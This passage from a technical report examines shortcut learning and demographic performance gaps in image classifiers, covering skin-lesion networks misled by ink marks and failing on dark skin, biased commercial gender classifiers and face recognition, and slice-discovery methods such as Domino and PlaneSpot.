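| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains at the Spanish hospital were small except for hernia, and the score for lung masses fell slightly. For pneumonia, the retrained network scored 0.541 and 0.549 on two American collections, not much better than guessing. Ark+, which was trained on many more collections, scored 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest despite its response to lung masses, so a model with a visible shortcut can still be the more accurate one.

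In the same editing test, adding a disease changed the retrained network's predictions for other diseases much less than before. This was partly expected, because the network had trained on the same kind of edits. It also developed the opposite problem, underestimating a disease when another was present. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to their synthetic images, in which they had added only one disease at a time, and suggest adding several to the same X-ray.

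## Skin-lesion classifiers: ink marks, rulers and too few dark-skinned patients

Skin-lesion classifiers estimate from a photograph whether a mole or other growth is malignant. Some have learned to react to marks that doctors leave in the picture, much as the COVID-19 detectors reacted to text markers. Many were also trained on very few photographs of dark skin. Investigators needed different methods to find the possible shortcut and the under-representation.

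### Ink around a mole

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had learned from more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifier that also shows deeper layers of the skin.

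The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink on the skin. They then cropped the marked pictures to show only the lesion. The counts below follow from the percentages they published.

| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Benign moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
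| With ink, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink pushed many more benign moles above the fixed score at which the network classifies a lesion as melanoma, raising the false-positive rate from 16% to 54%. The AUC fell much less, because it measures only how well the network ranks lesions, and the ink was on the melanomas as well as the moles. A developer who watched only the AUC would have underestimated the problem.

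Gradient heat maps linked the blue markings to the false positives. Given Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, such maps are weak evidence on their own. The paired photographs are much stronger evidence because they show the same mole with and without ink. Cropping is a less clean test because it removed the surrounding skin along with the ink. The network made fewer errors on the cropped pictures than on those that never had ink.

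Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common around the melanomas in the training images and that this may be the cause. Another possible cause is that the network had never seen ink and mistook it for the pigment of a bluish-white veil, a recognised sign of melanoma. Counting the marked images in the training set, or retraining without them, would help to decide between the two.

Rulers could mislead a classifier in a similar way. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University describes a dataset that combines pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth, and the two clinics use different cameras. A network can then associate rulers and camera quality with cancer. The clinic is the confounder, and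 these cues are missing when a patient takes a picture at home with a smartphone.

### Missed cancers on dark skin

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) test set from biopsied lesions at Stanford's clinics. They recorded each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The first version had 440 images, including 208 of types I–II and 207 of types V–VI. For each lesion on dark skin, the researchers looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same gender and similar age. A gap in a classifier's performance between the two groups is therefore unlikely to come from different diseases.

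The table gives the AUC of three classifiers for telling malignant from benign lesions. ModelDerm was trained on images of a mix of white and Asian patients, while DeepDerm and HAM 10000 were trained mostly on images of white patients. The last two columns leave out diseases with fewer than one case in 10,000 people.

| Classifier | Own test set | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
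|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

At the thresholds set on earlier data, DeepDerm detected about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 20 on light skin and 6 on dark skin. HAM 10000 missed nearly all the cancers in both groups because its threshold did not suit the new pictures.

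The researchers found this gap by measuring the error in each group, without any explanation method. Face analysis systems had shown a similar gap by skin type.

### Changing the data and changing the training

Worse performance on dark skin could come from the training data, the training procedure, or lesions being harder to recognise there. Daneshjou and colleagues first kept DeepDerm's training data and changed the procedure. They tried Group DRO, the reweighting method that Delzer and Bender also used, and two methods that make a network's inner activations similar across groups. With these methods, the AUC on dark skin was between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than the 0.50 from ordinary training.

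They later changed the training data instead. They expanded DDI to 656 images and fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on part of it. Derm.city's *Fine-tuning dermatology AI with diverse data* reports that the fine-tuning narrowed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

This is good evidence for a data cause, because the same networks did better on dark skin after they had seen more of it. More examples would not have helped if the network designs had been unable to learn these lesions or the photographs had lacked the necessary information. The failure of the three training methods also points to the data, though less strongly. DeepDerm's training images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers grouped them by source as a rough substitute, and the methods may have failed because those groups were wrong. The methods also could not have given more weight to pictures that nobody had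 collected.

The fine-tuning images widened the range of skin tones, but they also came from the same clinics as the test images, so the networks also adapted to those clinics' cameras and to lesions suspicious enough to biopsy. That should have helped on light skin too, so it is a poor explanation for the smaller performance gap between light and dark skin. A stricter comparison would fine-tune one copy of a network on images of light-skinned patients only and another on images of an equal number of dark-skinned patients.

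It is also unclear whether the classifiers did worse on dark skin because the training data had too few dark-skinned patients, because those patients' images were mislabeled, or both. Dermatologists label many training images by eye, and the 2022 version of the study found that they too do worse on dark skin. The DDI images corrected both problems at once, because they included more dark-skinned patients and every diagnosis came from a biopsy.

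### Skin tone or disease

Skin tone cannot account for most of the drop in AUC on DDI. Each classifier's AUC was 0.20 to 0.30 lower on light-skinned DDI patients than on its own test set, and a further 0.09 to 0.15 lower on dark-skinned patients. The first drop probably reflects harder lesions, unfamiliar diseases and different cameras.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue that disease generally matters more than skin tone for classifier performance. They froze the weights of four networks and trained a simple classifier on each one's features. With a network trained on skin cancer, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) was 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a collection dominated by conditions other than cancer, such as inflammation and infection. On DDI, the difference between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only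 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the network, and the worst group was not always the darkest.

Their comparison is rough. The two differences are on different scales, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the two-way DDI task and about 0.14 on the seven-way disease task. They also trained the simple classifier on DDI pictures of all skin tones before measuring the gap. This resembles the fine-tuning that had already narrowed the gap, so the earlier result would lead one to expect a small remaining gap. With 55 to 77 test images in each skin-tone group, chance alone would produce some difference between the best and worst groups.

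Their evidence about disease is more convincing. For each picture, they found the ten pictures with the most similar features and calculated the share with the same diagnosis. In the cancer-trained network, this share was 0.42 above chance for familiar conditions but only 0.06 above chance for unfamiliar ones. The network's features therefore hardly separated the unfamiliar conditions, which is a deeper problem than lacking names for them.

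In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier's errors were associated with several categories of skin condition and not with demographic factors. When they resampled one set of patients to match the mix of conditions in the development data, accuracy rose from 71% to 79%. However, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pools many studies, reports that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin.

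The gaps in skin tone and in the range of skin conditions are probably both real, and they call for different data. More pictures of melanoma on dark skin, for example, will not teach a network to recognise eczema. The skin-tone gap is harder to measure with the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to ultraviolet light and is only a rough guide to its colour.

The classifiers tested on DDI are also several years old. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) describes a newer foundation model, trained broadly and then adapted to particular tasks, that matched doctors with three to ten years' experience.

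### Counterfactual lesions for dermatologists to read

Measuring errors by group does not show which features a classifier uses. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) tried to identify those features by generating counterfactual images, as DeGrave had done earlier for chest X-rays. They audited DeepDerm, an older version of ModelDerm, two smartphone apps called Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

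For each classifier f they trained a generator G, which takes a photograph x and a target c from 0 to 9 and produces an altered photograph. Training pushes G towards pictures that look real and satisfy

f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05

so c = 0 asks for a malignancy score near 0.05 and c = 9 for one near 0.95. Another condition keeps the lesion recognisable. If G alters a photograph and then receives the original score as its target, it should approximately restore the original.

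An earlier version of the method compared the altered pictures with real pictures that had the target score. The generator could copy anything common in those pictures, even if it didn't affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues instead compared the altered pictures with all real pictures, so that the generator would be less likely to make changes that don't affect the score.

The researchers made a benign-looking and a malignant-looking version of each image. They discarded pairs that had visible defects or whose two versions fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold, which left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs for each classifier. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which or which classifier it came from, judged which looked more like a melanoma and noted every difference. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and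 the researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the dermatologists to use on the rest. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the two dermatologists would have spent roughly 48 hours in total on all 960 pairs.

All five classifiers relied on the darkness of the lesion, which differed in most pairs. They disagreed about much else.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
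| Pinker picture | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards malignant for Scanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary photographs |
| Prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm, rarely noted for the others |
| Darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs | Towards malignant, most often for SIIM-ISIC |

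Some of these features may be medically relevant. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is. A pink tint across the whole picture more likely comes from the lighting or the camera.

The tint was also the only feature the researchers could change by itself. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded each classifier's output. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, consistent with the counterfactuals. No comparable test exists for most of the other features, because nobody can reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment pattern without altering something else.

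A heat map would probably have missed the tint, and it could not have separated a lesion's darkness from its number of colours. DeGrave and colleagues make this argument but did not test heat maps in the same blinded reading, so the size of the advantage over heat maps is unknown.

#### Darker skin in the counterfactuals

DeGrave and colleagues suggest that the finding about darker surrounding skin helps explain the poorer performance on dark-skinned patients. SIIM-ISIC, the classifier that showed the effect most strongly, had trained only on images of light skin. But DeepDerm and ModelDerm missed more cancers in dark-skinned patients on DDI, which is puzzling because if darker skin raised the malignancy score, a classifier should miss fewer of these cancers and raise more false alarms.

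The two findings may concern different things, because the darkening in some counterfactuals was a shadow or a wider border around the lesion, and the generator cannot separate skin tone from lighting. Slightly darkening a photograph of a pale patient may also reveal little about how a classifier performs on type VI skin. The counterfactuals gave a reason to test the classifiers on dark skin, but they did not predict the missed cancers.

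### Scoring the dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT looks for possible shortcuts in a dataset without explaining any diagnostic model. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

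*Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, or uncertainty. Suppose a dataset has 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, with a ruler beside 80 of the malignant and 20 of the benign ones. Before we look for a ruler, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.72 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.28. If half of each group had a ruler, its utility would be 0. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for the number of categories and for chance agreement.)

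*Detectability* measures how well a network can predict the attribute A from the input image X. The researchers train a network to do this, obtain predictions Â for images it has not seen, and calculate MI(A; Â). With skin lesions, a network might predict the attribute indirectly, by first recognising the disease. If most of the cancers came from one year, for example, recognising cancer would help it predict the year. The researchers therefore train separate networks on the malignant and benign images.

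They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopic training images, leaving out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

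Year, height and width are the riskiest because they score highest on both measures. The networks could recognise the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. Image size and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, which leaves other traces in the picture.

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so the researchers estimated how much it could harm a network's performance. They inserted an artificial mark that a network can always detect and varied how well it predicted the diagnosis in training. They tested the networks on pictures in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility was similar to that of year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit, since a correlation is unlikely to reverse completely at a new clinic.

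G-AUDIT also works on text. In two of three tasks that classify stigmatising language in medical records, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A classifier that relies on the specialty could still treat groups unequally, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

High scores do not prove that a model will use an attribute, but *Data AUDIT* (2023) provides some support for the method. It introduced an earlier version and checked it against hundreds of trained models. That version reliably identified planted artefacts that were nearly invisible. An expert must still decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a fault, because a legitimate sign of disease would also score highly on both measures.

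### Faults that each audit can miss

G-AUDIT can flag the year of collection, which no dermatologist could identify by comparing two versions of a mole. Developers can also use it to find problems before they train a model, and to find correlations in the test set that would hide a shortcut. But it scores only recorded attributes. The ISIC audit could not rank ink, rulers, hair or colour tint because it had no column for them. The counterfactual audit found hair and tint because the dermatologists could describe whatever they saw, although it could easily miss a mark that appears in few pictures.

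The utility of 0.000 for skin colour means that skin colour did not predict malignancy in this dataset, so a network would gain little from using it as a shortcut. It does not measure whether the dataset had enough dark-skinned patients. The HAM 10000 images are part of ISIC 2019, which mostly shows light skin, and the network trained on them had an AUC of 0.57 on the dark-skinned DDI patients. Having very few such patients also limits the score. If they made up 2% of a dataset, the unadjusted utility of dark skin could not exceed 0.14 bits, whatever their diagnoses. Counting the patients of each skin type would have revealed the shortage, which G-AUDIT did not flag.

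The two audits may also have found effects of the same fault. Both used ISIC 2019 images, and a network could use a camera's colour balance, among other cues, to identify the year or the clinic. Neither team tested this. One test would be to give all the images the same colour balance and see whether the year becomes harder to detect.

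## Face analysis systems and darker-skinned women

Three years before the first version of the dermatology test set, two researchers built a similar one for faces to test gender classifiers, programs that label a face as male or female. Gender classification is a type of face analysis, which estimates an attribute such as sex or age from a picture. Face recognition instead compares pictures to decide whether they show the same person. A company can improve its software for one task and still have large gaps between groups in the other.

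### Error rates for four groups

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began with two existing test sets, IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, and Adience, a standard collection for gender classification. They gave each person a Fitzpatrick skin type and counted types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker. Darker-skinned women were rare in both sets, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. The table gives the make-up of each set in per cent.

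| Test set | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.4 |
| Adience | 7.4 | 6.4 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Parliamentarians | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China. The next table gives the percentage of each group that received the wrong label. (The paper calls this figure one minus the positive predictive value, but its numbers fit together only as the share of a group's members whom the classifier got wrong.)

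| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The older test sets would have hidden much of this failure. If IBM's classifier had the same four error rates on a test set with the same mix of groups as IJB-A, its total error would be 0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% = 5.1%, less than half of its 12.1% error on the parliamentarians. Buolamwini and Gebru found the failure by counting errors separately for each group, without using an explanation method.

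Skin type closely matched country in the portraits, and the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. To check whether picture quality explained the gap in error rates, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and 21% of the members had lighter skin. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, so the error rate for that group is uncertain, but poor pictures probably don't explain the whole gap.

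The cause was harder to establish because none of the three companies said what data it had trained on. IJB-A and Adience show only that public test sets lacked darker women, so under-representation in the training data was an inference. Buolamwini and Gebru were also cautious about blaming skin colour itself, suggesting that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Some later work leaves out this caution. For example, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the failure as "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices".

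### Lighter skin, no hair

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tried to find the cause of the accuracy gap by changing one feature at a time. Most of them worked at IBM, and they tested IBM's classifier as of August 2018, after the company had updated it. On their reconstruction of the parliamentarian set, which had 1,204 portraits, the classifier correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women.

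They first separated each picture into brightness and colour. The colour values of skin hardly varied across the portraits, so nearly all the difference between light and dark skin was in the brightness. This allowed them to change skin tone in two ways. The simpler method finds the most common brightness of the skin and adds a constant to the whole picture to shift that value to a new level. The second method finds the picture closest to the original whose skin has the same distribution of brightness as a chosen target. The second method gives more realistic results but takes much longer, so they used it with only ten target faces.

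| Change | Scores that moved by 0.1 or less | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 212 darker women, lightened by a constant | 86.6% | 5 corrected |
| 212 darker women, lightened to match a target | 76.6% | 9 corrected |
| 296 lighter women, darkened by a constant | 96.3% | 0 became wrong |
| 296 lighter women, darkened to match a target | 92.1% | 2 became wrong |

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone alone has a minimal effect. This slightly understates the effect found with the second method, since correcting the classification of nine of 212 women would raise accuracy by about 4 points, a quarter of the 16-point gap. The darker women's average score, on a scale from 0 for female to 1 for male, also moved slightly but significantly towards "female". Still, most of the gap remained after lightening. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) supports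 the conclusion with computer-generated faces that differed in chosen attributes. The classifiers in that study did worse on real portraits of dark-skinned women, but changing only the skin tone of a generated face had no consistent effect.

Hair length was the next possible cause, because most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. In the portraits, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women.

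| Hair | Darker women classified correctly | Lighter women classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

By these figures, accuracy on the darker women would rise by about 4 points if they had short hair as often as the lighter women did, leaving a gap of about 11 points. To remove hair from the pictures, the researchers cropped them to the face and trained new classifiers on the cropped faces. The gap remained, at 66.3% against 80.6% in one case, and they concluded that hair was not the cause either.

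The cropping experiment shows that a classifier can have the gap even when the pictures show no hair. It does not show that IBM's classifier did not use hair, because the experiment used other classifiers. In the study with generated faces, short hair raised the error rate for women, while hair length hardly affected it for men. Hair therefore probably contributed to the gap, at least in some classifiers.

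Finally, Muthukumar and colleagues used an explanation method, a relative of the counterfactual. For a picture X, it looks for the smallest fragment Δ that the network still gives the same label, by minimising

c · f_κ(X, Δ) + β‖Δ‖₁ + ‖Δ‖₂²

The first term penalises fragments that the network labels differently from X, and the other two keep Δ small. The constants c and β set the balance between these aims. IBM did not give access to its classifier's internals, so the researchers applied the method to a simple network they had trained on pictures of celebrities. Lips, eyes and cheeks were enough for the network to label a face "female", and the nose and forehead were enough for "male". The lips were often pink or red, possibly because celebrities wear more make-up than most people.

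From these fragments, the researchers suggested that differences in facial structure between women of European and African descent cause the gap. This is only a plausible guess, because the examples they show come from women whom the network classified correctly, and nobody changed the lips or cheeks of the misclassified women to see whether the label changed. The network was also much less accurate than IBM's, with 70.5% accuracy on darker-skinned women.

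These results are compatible with the under-representation account. Even if the network hardly reacts to skin tone, a training set with too few darker-skinned women would also have too few examples of their facial features, hairstyles and make-up. Muthukumar and colleagues had hoped to build a classifier that ignored skin tone, which would have reduced the need for diverse data. After the experiments, they called for training data that varied in ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status. If they are right, a company would gain little by darkening its existing photographs and would need pictures of more people.

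### What retraining changed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not just shifted errors from one group to another.

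Two companies that the first audit had not covered did worse. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 31.4% of the darker women, and the classifier from Kairos, a smaller company, mislabelled 22.5%. Nobody had measured the error of either classifier in 2017, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the two companies had improved without being named in an audit.

The new versions show that the old error rates were avoidable. The portraits must have contained enough information to classify most darker-skinned women correctly, so poor lighting and camera limits were not the main cause of Microsoft's and Face++'s errors.

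It is less certain whether the training data caused the errors. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data, collected more pictures with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Any of these changes could have reduced the error, and the companies did not publish enough detail to separate their effects. As with the fine-tuned skin-lesion classifiers, the new pictures may also have had better labels and been taken with different cameras. The parliamentarians' portraits were public, so a company could also have rebuilt the test set and tuned its classifier to it, though there is no evidence that any did.

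A cleaner experiment would vary only the group's share of the training data and use the same test pictures throughout. A learning curve, which tracks the error as examples are added, would also help.

Outside researchers can at least inspect public data. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) found substantial imbalances in skin tone in two widely used collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. Muthukumar and colleagues had trained their network on CelebA, which contains images of celebrities.

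Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, came closer to the cleaner experiment by training the same network design on three public datasets. They built the third, BalancedFace, by filling gaps in the other two to even out age, race and gender. The table gives the share of each group that the network labelled correctly.

| Training data | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
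|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.550 | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| FairFace | 0.650 | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.747 |
| BalancedFace | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.760 |

Bahiru and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the make-up of the data. But they tested each network on held-out pictures from its own dataset, so the test sets differed too. The gain for Black women also came with a loss for Black men. Averaged over the two sexes, accuracy on Black people was 0.74, 0.70 and 0.73. The network trained on BalancedFace was thus less likely to label a Black person male, but no better at telling Black women from Black men.

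### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition software can miss a match between two pictures of the same person, or it can match pictures of two different people, which is a false positive. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that such differences persisted in NIST's latest results.

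The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 pictures. In some searches the volunteer's picture was not in the database, so any match above the software's similarity threshold was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for White people. The database held about 30,000 pictures of each sex in each of three ethnic groups, so an excess of Black women in the database cannot explain the result. The rate for Black women is based on only 60 volunteers, each photographed several times.

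Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false positives, but the software then found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of the White and 98% of the Asian volunteers. The tested version dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since bought a replacement, which can run at settings without significant differences between groups, according to the department's *Summary* (2025).

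None of these tests shows what caused the differences, since the testers did not control the training data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes only that false positives can differ because a group is under-represented in training. Consistent with this explanation, NIST's 2019 summary, reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2019), reports that false positives were frequent for East Asian faces in general but rare in a number of algorithms developed in China. Those developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, though their algorithms may have differed in other ways.

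### Varying a group's share in training

In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) trained recognition networks on subsets of CelebA in which the share of women rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Every subset had 70,000 pictures of 3,967 people. Each network was tested on the same 406 women and 406 men. For each test picture, it had to pick out another picture of the same person.

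In general, the networks became more accurate for each sex as its share of the training data grew, so under-representation does cause errors in these networks. Accuracy rose most steeply as a group's share went from zero to about 10%, and more slowly after that. But the networks were still less accurate for women at a 50% share, and the gap closed only when about 90% of the people in the training data were women. Something else must make the women's pictures harder to match, and this experiment does not identify it.

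An experiment with race gave a similar result. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) describes four training sets with progressively fewer White people, beginning with one balanced by race. Models trained on the first three were most accurate for White people. The accuracy gaps between groups shrank as the White share fell, although the data became less balanced.

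The newest attempt to balance training data uses synthetic faces. In *SynthFaces* (2026), a network trained on racially balanced synthetic faces had an average ratio of 1.10 between racial groups' error rates on five benchmarks, where 1 means equal error rates. The ratio was 1.53 for a network trained on Vec2Face, another synthetic dataset. The first network was less accurate overall, and the two datasets may differ in more than their racial balance.

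Neither controlled experiment varied the share of darker-skinned women, and both concern face recognition. They make it plausible that having very few darker-skinned women in the training data harmed the commercial gender classifiers, but they also give reason to doubt that equal shares alone would have closed the gap. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that when one unbalanced collection is split into training and test data, the measured gap may be smaller than the real one. In recognition, a group with few people in the database also has fewer look-alikes there, which makes its members easier to find. This can offset the harm from having too few of them in training.

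## An object detector and the groups it fails on

Buolamwini and Gebru could count errors on darker-skinned women because they had labelled every portrait by sex and skin type. Most image collections have no such labels, and a developer may not know which ones to add. For example, a stop-sign detector might fail in snow, but the developer can't count those errors separately if nobody has recorded the weather in the test pictures. *Slice discovery* methods search automatically for groups on which a model often fails. They cluster the test pictures, much as SpRAy clusters heat maps, and return the clusters with many errors. A person then looks at each cluster and tries to work out what its pictures have in common.

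### Clustering pictures by content and error

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step method of the same name. The first step converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The embeddings come from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which can also embed phrases in the same space.

Domino then clusters the pictures with a mixture model, which assumes that each picture belongs to one of several slices. For picture i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the true label and ŷᵢ the prediction of the model under test. The fit maximises

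Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ stands for membership of slice j. The constant γ sets how much the label and the prediction count relative to the content. Suppose a bird detector relies on the sky and answers "bird" for pictures of empty sky. These look much like pictures of a bird in the sky, so clustering by content alone (γ = 0) might put both kinds in one slice. With a larger γ, the fit improves if they are in separate slices, because their true labels differ.

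Domino's last step is to describe each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and looks for the phrase that best matches the remainder. If a slice contains pictures of broccoli on pizza, subtracting the average broccoli embedding should leave something close to "pizza".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known weak group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some contradicted a spurious correlation, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For the groups that contradicted a correlation, a simple baseline that sorted the pictures only by true label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering. This makes sense in the bird example, where the false positives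 are already the pictures of empty sky.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the tested network's own last-layer activations instead of CLIP. It compresses them to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence as a third coordinate and clusters the result. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 30 errors in 40 pictures scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, while one with five errors in five pictures scores 5.

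The choice of embedding affects which faults a method can find. In Domino's tests on photographs, the network's own activations generally did much worse than CLIP, but the difference was much smaller for spurious correlations. A network that relies on a cue has to represent it somewhere in its activations, but it may represent other causes of error poorly. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation during training, so clustering their activations can miss errors caused by the way an image was taken.

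Plumb and colleagues planted weak groups by mislabelling them in the training data. With computer-drawn shapes, PlaneSpot found 88% of the groups and Domino found 64%. With photographs, PlaneSpot found 48% and Domino 38%, even with a looser criterion for success. Both methods did worse when a model had several weak groups, as real models probably do.

### Fifteen students describe the slices

These tests compare clusters with groups the researchers already knew. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked whether people who look at the clusters reach correct conclusions about a model with no planted faults. They trained a network on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, to detect which of 91 kinds of object a picture contains. They then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its test pictures of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they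 made slices from random errors.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. Each slice had 20 pictures with the network's errors marked. For each slice, the participant described one group on which the network might do badly and selected the pictures that matched the description. Three people saw each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 hypotheses.

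To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test pictures of that object by similarity to the description. From the top 80, they kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 pictures most similar to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching pictures. For 44 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 matching pictures, so they could test only the other 136.

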